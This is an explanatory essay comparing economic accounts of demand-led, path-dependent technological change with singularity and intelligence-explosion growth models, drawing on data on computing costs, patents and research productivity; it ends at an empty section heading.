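# Demand, path dependence and the direction of technological change, compared with singularity models

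## What do the two accounts of technological change claim?

Technological change is the process by which people invent, improve and spread ways of making and doing things. Economists and historians who study its direction hold that buyers, rules and earlier choices direct invention, so that a few technologies improve very fast and most improve slowly. A second group of writers, from mathematics, computer science and growth economics, argue that each advance helps to bring about the next, so growth may speed up until it reaches a "singularity".

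Computers and passenger aircraft are useful test cases. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. If that means power per dollar, the cost of a given calculation fell by about 35% a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the fall at 53% a year, but that rate, compounded from 1940 to 2014, would cut the cost by 24 orders of magnitude, and the full scale of his own chart covers only 16. Even the lower rate is very fast. Airliners, by contrast, slowed down. According to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots, while the airliners of 2009 cruised at 480 to 510.

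Engineers have kept improving aircraft, but in fuel economy, which airlines would pay for, rather than speed. Mark Drela, the aeronautics professor who answers MIT's question, gives fuel as the first reason: flying faster burns more of it per passenger-mile. Newer engines send most of their air around the turbine instead of through it, which saves fuel and works best at lower speeds. Bans on sonic booms over land also removed much of the market for supersonic aircraft such as Concorde. This fits the first account very well. Someone from the second camp would look at computers instead, and ask what happens once a technology that improves so fast begins to do some of the inventing.

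### Rate and direction

The rate of technological change is how fast technology improves overall, and its direction is which technologies get improved. One can change without the other. If a country's best engineers moved from jet engines to software, the direction would change at once, but the rate might rise, fall or stay the same. People who talk loosely about "accelerating technology" often mistake a fact about direction, such as the very rapid improvement of chips, for a fact about the rate.

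Economists usually measure the rate of technological change by the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output, and treat the remainder as technical progress. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Inputs then grow by about 1.7% and total factor productivity by about 1.3%. The remainder also includes whatever else the statisticians missed, such as better management or improvements in quality that price indices overlook. It is an average over the whole economy, so rapid progress in one industry can have little visible effect on it. By Nordhaus's figures, total factor productivity grew by only 1.0% a year in the United States from 2000 to 2014.

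Researchers often measure the direction of technological change by counting patents. Patent offices sort grants by technical field and keep records going back a long way, so a historian can see inventors moving from, say, harness-making to motor cars. But many firms keep inventions secret, and the habit of patenting differs between industries and shifts when the law changes. A simple count also gives every patent the same weight, though most are worth very little and a few are worth a great deal. A surge of patents in a field is better evidence that people were working on the technology than that it improved much.

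### Two lines of thought

John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that input prices influence the direction of invention. When one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so high wages lead to labour-saving machines. Jacob Schmookler, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), compared patents with investment in industries such as the railways and concluded that inventors followed the market. Later economists built such ideas into the theory of directed technical change, in which inventors choose what to improve by comparing expected profits across fields. They call the pull of more or richer buyers the market size effect. Giovanni Dosi (1982) argued that engineers in a field share a "technological paradigm", a common picture of the device and of the problems worth solving, and that improvement follows the path this picture suggests.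 Paul David (1985) thought the QWERTY keyboard had survived because typists had already learned it and manufacturers built for those typists. His case became the standard example of path dependence, in which today's outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The strong form is lock-in, where a technology keeps its lead because it is already ahead, even if a rival would have served as well or better.

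The singularity literature begins with Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, which recalled their conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back further, to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and in 1909 expected the curve of progress to turn vertical by 2025. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) added a mechanism, which Adams and Ulam had lacked. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, named the idea and popularized it, above all in a 1993 paper for NASA. In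 Fisher and Severini's reading, his argument there relied on the general acceleration of technology, on Good's explosion, and on competition, since people with so much to gain would do anything to build such machines first. Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the singularity would arrive in the mid-2040s.

### What "singularity" means

Writers on the singularity did not all describe the same event, and Fisher and Severini cite a survey that found nine overlapping versions. The differences between three of these versions matter for the argument with those who emphasize demand and path dependence.

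In mathematics, a quantity reaches a singularity when it passes every finite value before a definite date. An economy would do this if it doubled in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date, as it would if growth gained one percentage point each decade forever. Both are explosive growth in the strict sense, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list a single step up to a faster steady growth rate as a possibility separate from explosive growth. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth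 from near zero to something over 2% a year.

Nobody expects to see infinite output, so a modeller who derives a Type II explosion has found a date by which some assumption of the model must fail. The interesting question is how far growth gets before then. Economists who want an observable criterion therefore set a threshold for growth. Nordhaus dates the singularity from when economic growth crosses 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under four years.

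Vinge compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to a black hole, because beyond a certain point people can no longer foresee what will happen. His sense of the singularity is a claim about the limits of prediction and includes no number. It can hold when the economic senses don't, and vice versa. An economy might grow predictably at 25% a year for a decade by covering deserts with robot factories, and then stop growing. Or machines might out-think everyone and leave forecasters unable to predict what comes next, while output grew by only 3% a year because houses and power lines still took as long to build as before.

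### From steered invention to no singularity

Whether a few rapidly improving technologies can drive growth across a whole economy depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good or input with another as relative prices change. For most people it is high between tea and coffee, and it is probably low between mobile data and haircuts. Suppose a household spends $50 a month each on data and haircuts, and the price of data halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, the household will use about 1.4 times as much data per haircut as before. Because data now costs half as much, it will spend only about 70 cents on data for every dollar on haircuts. If the elasticity is 2, it will use four times as much data per haircut and spend two dollars on data for every dollar on haircuts. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the split of the budget will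 not change.

When the elasticity of substitution between two goods is below one, economists call them complements, and the good that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending. Spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, a pattern known as the Baumol effect after the economist William Baumol. The same arithmetic applies to a firm choosing between computers and staff.

Sceptics of the singularity argue that buyers, rules and earlier choices steer invention, and that progress is therefore fast in some technologies and slow in most. They conclude that the singularity will not happen, because the slow technologies will hold back the rest. Each of these claims has evidence behind it, but the two inferences connecting them are weak.

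Hicks's mechanism can also make progress more even, by steering invention towards lagging sectors. Suppose chips become very cheap while electricity does not. Electricity then makes up most of the cost of running a computer, so inventors can earn more by finding ways to save it, and more of them try. Aghion and colleagues describe a related model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which researchers can either automate an existing task or discover a new one. If the two kinds of research keep pace with each other, growth and capital's share of income both stay steady, even though profit steers all of the research. Data are needed to establish how strongly lagging sectors attract invention in practice.

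Uneven progress does not show that anyone steered technology, because physical limits can also cause it. Aghion and colleagues point out that machine computation has become faster by a factor of about 10<sup>11</sup> since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains. Power plants are constrained by Carnot's theorem, a law of physics that caps the share of heat an engine can turn into work, however strong the demand. Drela's explanation of the slower airliner also includes both physical and political causes, since fuel costs depend partly on physics and noise bans are political decisions.

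The more important inference, that uneven progress rules out a singularity, holds only if the economy cannot do without the slow technologies and cannot easily replace them. Tasks that meet these conditions are weak links, which limit output however much the other tasks improve. Aghion and colleagues find that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a superintelligence able to push productivity to infinity in only some tasks would not produce infinite output, because the tasks it could not improve would set the limit. The result reverses when the elasticity is above one. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour in which only information capital (computers, software and the like) improves, by 10% a year. Even with such uneven progress, an elasticity of 1.25 between labour and capital causes production to shift towards the improving input, and growth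 becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The simulation shows only that this is possible, and when Nordhaus tested the idea on American data he concluded that the singularity was not near.

The intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly one, is perhaps the most difficult for sceptics. Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion can then occur without machines taking over every task. In one of their examples, it is enough for machines to do half the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. Automation in that economy would look extremely uneven to the people living in it.

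Sceptics may also be right about the singularity because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If that tendency is strong enough, growth will not explode even if machines do all the research and every technology improves at the same speed. This is a serious objection to a singularity, but it does not depend on what steers technological change.

Vinge, like Hicks and Schmookler, assumed that rewards direct effort, but he expected competition to direct it at the one technology that could improve itself. Researchers who study the direction of technological change cannot rule this out in advance. They would have to show that buyers and governments want something else, or that the self-improving technology would run into weak links that money could not remove. The answer may also depend on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Weak links that rule out infinite output could still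 allow growth of 20% a year, and they have little bearing on whether the future becomes unpredictable.

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends largely on assumptions about the course of history, and much less on technical knowledge. They call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that everyone on either side has to take a position on whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks of an increasingly complex economy. They expect stagnation if bottlenecks outpace innovations, steady growth if the two keep pace with each other, and a singularity if innovations outpace bottlenecks.

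They also hold that none of these matters is open to scientific proof. That seems right for the boldest claims, such as Kurzweil's extension of his law of progress back to the beginning of the universe, but one of their own cases suggests that it goes too far for the path of particular technologies. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still climbing. Although Modis had called his forecast notional, it was specific enough to be checked, and it was wrong.

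## How do singularity models derive ever-faster growth?

Singularity models also make claims that people can check. Most of them rest on some version of one equation, which relates the speed at which technology improves to the level it has already reached:

dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup>

In the equation dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup>, S is the level of technology, dS/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and β is the strength of diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each advance to need more research than the last. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S<sup>−β</sup>. As technology advances, growth slows if β is positive and stays steady if β is zero. If β is negative, returns to research increase and growth speeds up.

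### Three cases

Suppose S starts at 1, so technology initially grows at 100% per unit of time in every case. The unit could be a decade or a century.

| β | Solution | S at t = 1 | S at t = 1.9 | S at t = 2 | Length of first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | S = 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | infinite | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |
| 0 | S = e<sup>t</sup> | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
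| 0.5 | S = (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |

When β is −0.5, the solution's denominator falls to zero at t = 2, so the solution grows without limit as t approaches 2. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.

Technology helps to improve itself in all three cases. With β at 0.5, it gains more in the second unit of time (1.75) than in the first (1.25), but its growth rate falls from 100% at the start to 50% by t = 2 and 17% by t = 10. A forecaster who knows only that a technology improves itself therefore can't tell whether its growth rate will explode, stay constant or fall.

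The equation makes steady growth look unlikely, since it requires β to be exactly zero. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can also accelerate without reaching a singularity. If dS/dt equals S multiplied by its logarithm, any starting point above 1 leads to the milder Type I explosion, in which S stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if the number of researchers grew with S and each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community expanded.

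### Machines that design machines

Good thought that his intelligence explosion was bound to happen, but the three cases show that he needed a further assumption. Growth economists usually make progress depend on the number of researchers as well as on existing technology. In the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and that Ord uses,

dS/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>S<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, the growth rate falls over time, as in the last row of the table.

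Now suppose machines do the research and S measures how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling S then doubles the number of machine researchers that the same chips can run, so L rises in proportion to S. The exponent on S goes up from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, and growth explodes if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the model has a singularity. If λ is 0.4 with the same β, the exponent is 0.9 and growth slows down, even though machines do all the research and keep getting more efficient at it.

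Good's explosion therefore depends on whether the extra research labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats diminishing returns as the obstacle, and counts an acceleration as an explosion only if it sustains itself. The calculation above describes an explosion of labour, because it increases the number of researchers but not their ability. Ord thinks economists have yet to model a rise in intelligence itself.

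The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas Good's machines arrive one after another. Ord calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the generation time. In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, machine researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Working twice as fast, they do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the generation time can't fall below a month, at most 48 rounds fit into four years, and the computers' speed stays finite.

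Ord proves that in models of this kind a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. He thinks this very unlikely in practice, because a new way of making chips can take decades to develop and a better way of training AI systems takes months. Growth could still speed up enormously. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while research moved from human to machine speed, continue for a while at a very fast but steady rate, and then level off.

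### More people, more ideas

For most of history, any such loop had to run through people. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop with two assumptions. The first is that inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will then improve technology twice as fast. The second, from Malthus, is that population grows until income per head falls back to the level at which births only replace deaths, so better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher income per head.

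Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the equation above with β = −1. A world of 200 million people has twice the growth rate of a world of 100 million, so population grows from 200 to 400 million in half the time it took to grow from 100 to 200 million.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population over the past million years. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth. In his simplest regression, population accounted for 92% of the variation in the growth rate, though this fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. The early figures are very rough estimates based on archaeology,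 but Stone Age growth was so slow that even large errors would not remove the upward trend.

Two quantities can both rise steeply for separate reasons, so Kremer also compared places that had different populations and could not exchange ideas. After the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. The Old World had the most land and presumably the most people at the start, and by 1500 it had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

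Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120. This suggests a link, but bigger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. The model predicted the ranking much better than the population densities. When Kremer tuned it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500. The figure in his own source is 0.36, which is at the low end of the estimates.

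Kremer's simple model also has a date at which population becomes infinite. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors had calculated such a date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that the date marked the limit of the equation and that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), his curve was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections were, but population began to fall behind it around 1993.

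Population growth fell below the curve because richer people had fewer children, and a fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this. People can reproduce only so fast, so income per head starts to rise once technology improves quickly enough. Extra income raises the number of surviving children when incomes are low but reduces it when they are high, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable. By the rule of half a percentage point of growth per billion people, world population should have grown by about 2.3% a year in the 1980s, but it grew by only 1.8%.

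### A date from ten thousand years of output

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for the same pattern in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He fitted a growth equation to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. The equation includes random shocks, so his result is a spread of dates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, reports a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* restates the result as a 50% chance of infinite output before 2047.

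An even chance leaves much uncertain, and it accounts only for uncertainty within the model, which assumes that the pattern of the past ten thousand years still holds. Roodman stressed that the range of possible futures is wide and includes an economic implosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* presents his model as an "outside view", meaning a forecast from the historical record alone. It contrasts this with the more usual reasoning that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

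The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the figures for early world output are estimates. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) recounts that the historian Brad De Long filled a long gap in the data by taking a relation between population growth and income per head, which seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950, and applying it to earlier times. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so early world output is roughly population multiplied by a constant. A curve that fits these figures therefore largely repeats Kremer's evidence on population.

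Economic growth has stopped accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that growth has not increased since 1880, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Both attribute the change to birth rates. For most of the past ten thousand years, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. When richer societies stopped having more children, extra output no longer led to more inventors. If research has diminishing returns, a steadily growing population can sustain only steady growth.

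This explanation fits the facts well, but it undermines any date found by extending the curve. It also leaves open a new feedback loop. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI systems able to replace workers would restore the old pattern, because an economy can turn extra output into more machines much as farming societies turned it into more people. Using a published estimate of diminishing returns in the American economy, they show that growth would accelerate if doubling the stock of machines, with technology unchanged, raised output by more than about 60%. They concede that institutions may explain economic history better than population does, in which case adding machine workers might have less effect.

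### When investment speeds up growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) derived faster growth from investment instead of population. He uses "capital" for anything that helps produce what people want, including skills. Technology determines which projects are possible, and investors fund them from best to worst, until the last one returns just enough to be worth funding. How much they are willing to invest depends on human nature, particularly their impatience and dislike of risk.

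Over a wide range, people save much more when the return rises slightly. Better technology then mostly raises the share of capital that people invest, and growth stays slow. But as that share nears its limit, the supply of capital stops responding to higher returns. New projects then push up the rate of return instead, and growth can become very fast.

In Hanson's model, growth rises sharply with the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. He estimated that this share was 34% in 1995, when population was growing by 1.4% a year. He assumed that people discount the future by 3% a year and, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors keep half of the total return on their projects while everyone else gets the rest. His equations then give a total return of 10% a year on the worst project undertaken, and growth of 2% a year in consumption per head. If the share were 45% and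 nothing else changed, the return would be 32% and growth 13%. At 48%, the return would be 80% and growth 37%.

Very fast growth requires a world in which even the least attractive investment pays 80% a year. A brilliant invention in one industry would not bring that about. Hanson argues that it might not raise growth at all, because rivals would race to start each project as soon as it offered a normal return, using up any excess return. Fast growth needs technologies that improve almost every kind of capital. He lists land, energy, specialized labour, courts and regulatory approval among the inputs that could hold everything else back if they lagged. He writes that even free electricity generation would make little difference at first, because most of the price consumers pay is for transmission.

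Hanson thought that no single technology was likely to meet these conditions, but that all technologies together might do so in about a century and a half. He based this on the growth of investment since 1750. He had figures for only four dates, the earliest based on two countries, and he used his own model to calculate investment at each date. His estimate is no more reliable than Roodman's, and it falls a century later.

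### A succession of S-curves

As Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's argument, each technology follows an S-curve, and when the curve flattens, a successor takes over and improves faster. In computing, relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Kurzweil holds that these successive curves add up to exponential growth, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. On his view, if chips stop improving, another technology will continue the trend.

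S-curves add up to an exponential only under certain conditions. If a new technology arrives every ten years and its ceiling is ten times as high as the last, the total grows about tenfold per decade. If each new technology adds only as much as the one before, the total grows in a straight line. If the technologies also take longer to arrive, progress slows. Kurzweil's result therefore depends on his assumption that successors will keep arriving on time and keep multiplying the total. The history of computing supports this assumption for computing, but gives less reason to expect successors in every other field, such as transatlantic travel.

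Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he did not expect anything to become infinite. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred an equation in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and whose curve never becomes vertical, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

Modis objected that the succession as a whole must also follow an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a technology at 10% of its ceiling has lost only 10% of its initial growth rate, even though it is little more than three doublings from the ceiling. A long record of steady growth is therefore almost no guide to how much growth is left. Kurzweil replied to objections of this kind that physics does limit computation, but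 at a level so far above present machines that the singularity would come long before the curve bent.

Modis's failed forecast of internet use is weaker evidence for Kurzweil than it may seem. Modis was right that growth would level off, since the share of people online cannot exceed 100%, but he misjudged the ceiling. His dispute with Kurzweil is also about the height of a ceiling, so his error is a reason to distrust curve-fitting on either side.

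Models of accelerating growth and predictions of an S-curve could both be right. Ord argues that a model of accelerating growth may fit only a short period and still cover a huge range of capabilities before the curve flattens. If the ceiling is high enough, the steep part of an S-curve would look like an explosion to the people living through it. For AI, growth might stop at the best possible silicon chip, at the limits of neural networks, or earlier because some subjects lack training data.

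### Technology as a single number

All of these models treat technology, or capital, as a single quantity. Kremer's measure covers both the plough and the spear-thrower, and Hanson combines all forms of capital into one. Such models can describe how fast progress happens, but not what people invent, for whom, or with whose permission.

Ignoring the mix of technologies is harmless if the mix has no effect on the feedback. This is nearly true of the early history Kremer describes. Better ploughs and better irrigation both produced more food, which supported more people, and over thousands of years a useful idea could spread even if many farmers rejected it at first. The simplification also does little harm if technologies advance at roughly the same rate, or if buyers can easily switch from slowly improving technologies to faster ones.

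A singularity model becomes misleading when the feedback it assumes depends on a particular technology or a particular decision. The best historical example is the end of accelerating population growth. Technology kept improving, but people spent their higher incomes on things other than more children. Von Foerster's equation left out that choice, and Kremer had to add a separate relation between income and births to account for it.

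Requiring permission can matter in the same way. If every new generation of AI had to pass a six-month safety review before it could work on the next, that rule alone would make a singularity impossible under Ord's theorem, because generation times could never approach zero. Growth could still be explosive, since each generation could bring a larger proportional improvement than the last. A review of robot taxis would barely affect the loop in which AI improves AI. A model that represents technology as a single number cannot distinguish between these two reviews.

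How fast a technology appears to improve also depends on the measure chosen. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. A machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, which may only mean that the task was easy. Ord warns that the efficiency of AI systems could in principle rise without limit while they remained poor at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

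Economists can avoid some of these difficulties by giving each sector its own level of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) does this for research, and lets progress in one sector make research in others more productive. In this model, growth explodes only if these spillovers and the extra research that higher output funds together outweigh diminishing returns.

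## Has progress been even across technologies?

Technologies with cost records have improved at very different rates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from beer and bulk chemicals to transistors. The costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by 30% a year or more. None of the other 61 technologies fell in cost by more than about 11% a year.

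| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% |
| Electric cookers | 22 | −2% |
| Petrol | 23 | 0% |

Some technologies have gone much longer without improving. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much when Farmer and Lafond wrote as it did in 1890, and electricity from new American nuclear plants cost two or three times as much as it had from the early plants. Airliner speeds levelled off in the 1960s.

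Differences in yearly rates of improvement compound into large gaps. A technology whose performance per dollar improves by 5% a year is 4.3 times as good after 30 years, while one that improves by 40% a year is about 24,000 times as good. If the two started level, the faster one would then offer about 5,600 times as much performance per dollar as the slower one.

Computing, too, once improved slowly. Nordhaus estimated that computer performance per dollar rose by a factor of between one and five trillion in the twentieth century, after rising by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before, or about 2% a year. He later reported that the cost of computing fell by 53% a year, which is faster than his own chart shows. The figure would match the chart if it were the yearly growth in computations per dollar. Nordhaus also thought that gains in chip speed might have slowed in the decade before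 he wrote, but that better software and parallel processing had made up for it in many applications. Kurzweil's forecasts start from the growth in computer performance, which is among the fastest on record.

### Estimates for 1,757 fields

Few engineers measure the same thing in the same way for decades, so reliable records cover only a small part of technology. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to predict the missing improvement rates from patents.

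The researchers first sorted about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into fields. Each patent carries codes from an American classification and an international one, and the researchers treated patents that shared a pair of codes as a field. One such pair, covering internal-combustion engines, contains about 20,000 patents. They dropped pairs with fewer than 100 patents and pairs that overlapped less than expected by chance. This left 1,757 fields containing 97% of the patents.

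Patents cite earlier patents, so citations form paths from older inventions to newer ones. A patent's centrality score is higher when more of these paths run through it. Age and citation habits also affect the score, so the researchers compared it with the patent's scores in 1,000 networks in which they had shuffled the citations but preserved features such as the citations' ages. They then ranked each year's patents on a scale from 0 to 1.

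For 30 technologies, Magee and other researchers had already measured improvement directly. In earlier work with a closely related centrality score, Triulzi and co-authors had found a correlation of 0.8 between a field's average score and the logarithm of its improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted an equation to the same 30 technologies and applied it to all 1,757 fields:

k = c × e<sup>6.22X</sup>

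X is the average centrality of a field's patents, k is the field's predicted yearly rate of improvement, and c is a scaling factor. If c stays the same, raising X by 0.1 multiplies k by about 1.9, and a field with an average centrality of 0.9 is predicted to improve twelve times as fast as one with an average of 0.5.

According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the published version of the study predicts improvement rates from 2% to 216% a year, with more than 80% of fields below 25%. In the 2020 draft, over 60% of fields were below 12.5%. The slowest included candles, coat hangers and hammocks, and the fastest twenty all involved software. Some large, economically important fields were also slow: 13% a year for batteries and fuel cells, 7% for pharmaceuticals and 6.5% for oil and gas drilling. Of the 174 fields in computing and communications, 106 were improving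 faster than integrated circuits, compared with only about 6% of the other fields.

The predicted rates for the slow majority of technologies agree well with Farmer and Lafond's direct measurements, but the fastest predictions deserve much less trust. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives measured rates for 27 technologies, the fastest of which improved by 65% a year. A prediction of 216% a year is far outside that range, on a curve that rises exponentially. It implies that a kind of software for exchanging information more than triples in performance every year and gets 100,000 times better in a decade. It is hard to say what about the software could have improved that much. Its patents may be central simply because software has so many uses.

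### How much research each advance takes

A technology can improve quickly because it is easy to improve or because many people are working on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) separated the two by measuring research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a thousand people once raised chip density by 40% in a year and the same gain now takes two thousand, research productivity has halved. To make the number of researchers comparable across years, the economists divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

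The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) covers a study which found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year. Density kept doubling about every two years because firms kept adding researchers.

Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Crop yields kept rising fairly steadily, but research on better seed for corn and soybeans grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. In drug development, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while research productivity, measured by newly approved drugs, fell to about a fifth of its starting level. *The great productivity stagnation*, by Warsh, quotes their estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years. To keep growth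 constant, the country would have to double its research effort just as often. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) later repeated the analysis with data on firms in Germany and China and found research productivity falling in both countries.

Diminishing returns to research are much weaker per doubling in chips than in the economy at large, even though research productivity has fallen slightly faster in chips. Chip density doubles in two years, and the number of researchers had to grow by only about 15% in that time. If productivity in the whole economy grows by 1.5% a year, it takes 46 years to double. If research effort must double every 13 years, it will have to rise nearly twelvefold over those 46 years. In the equation of the singularity models, β is thus about 0.2 for chips and about 3.5 for this economy, assuming no duplication of effort among researchers (λ = 1).

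Bloom and his colleagues measure researchers' output in percentage gains because economic growth is itself a percentage. That makes sense for studying whether growth can speed up, but the measure doesn't show that researchers have become worse at inventing or accomplish less in absolute terms. If the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold over 40 years. With 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors as before.

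The economy-wide figure is also less reliable than the one for chips. Total factor productivity can change for reasons unrelated to research, and it may miss the value of new products that researchers create. Studies of particular technologies avoid some of these problems, but transistor counts omit other gains that firms seek from chip research, such as lower power consumption and fewer defects.

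### Doubts about the measurements

Changes in quality can make a technology's progress look slower than it was. Farmer and Lafond use the price of television sets, which understates progress because the sets also became much better. Similarly, a safer or cleaner power station costs more to build, so the technology may seem to be declining when the public is getting something it asked for. Some of the rise in nuclear costs came from such improvements.

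Even for computers, economists who tried to adjust prices for quality found very different rates of decline. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reports that early studies found prices falling by 15% to 30% a year, and later ones by 25% to 45%. Over 30 years, a computer of given quality becomes about 130 times cheaper at 15% a year and about 60 million times cheaper at 45%.

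The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, but they burn much less fuel per passenger. Nordhaus reports that the fastest supercomputers gained speed at 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, but a government can get a faster supercomputer by buying more chips. Basnet and Magee use ratios of what users want from a device to something they have to give up for it, such as money, weight or space. This is reasonable, but it builds users' wishes into the measurement. A researcher testing whether demand steers progress could therefore find fast progress in what buyers care about partly because nobody recorded progress in anything else.

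Successful technologies are also more likely to have records. Farmer and Lafond chose their 66 technologies mainly by whether data existed, and they left 13 out of their forecasting tests because the evidence of improvement was too weak. Those 13 included petrol, crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The 30 technologies that Singh and colleagues used to fit their equation needed long performance records, which few people keep for devices that never sold. Patent data also hardly cover work such as nursing or cutting hair. These gaps probably make average progress look faster than it was. But the missing technologies are mostly slow ones, so a complete survey would probably still show uneven progress.

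### Why some technologies improve faster

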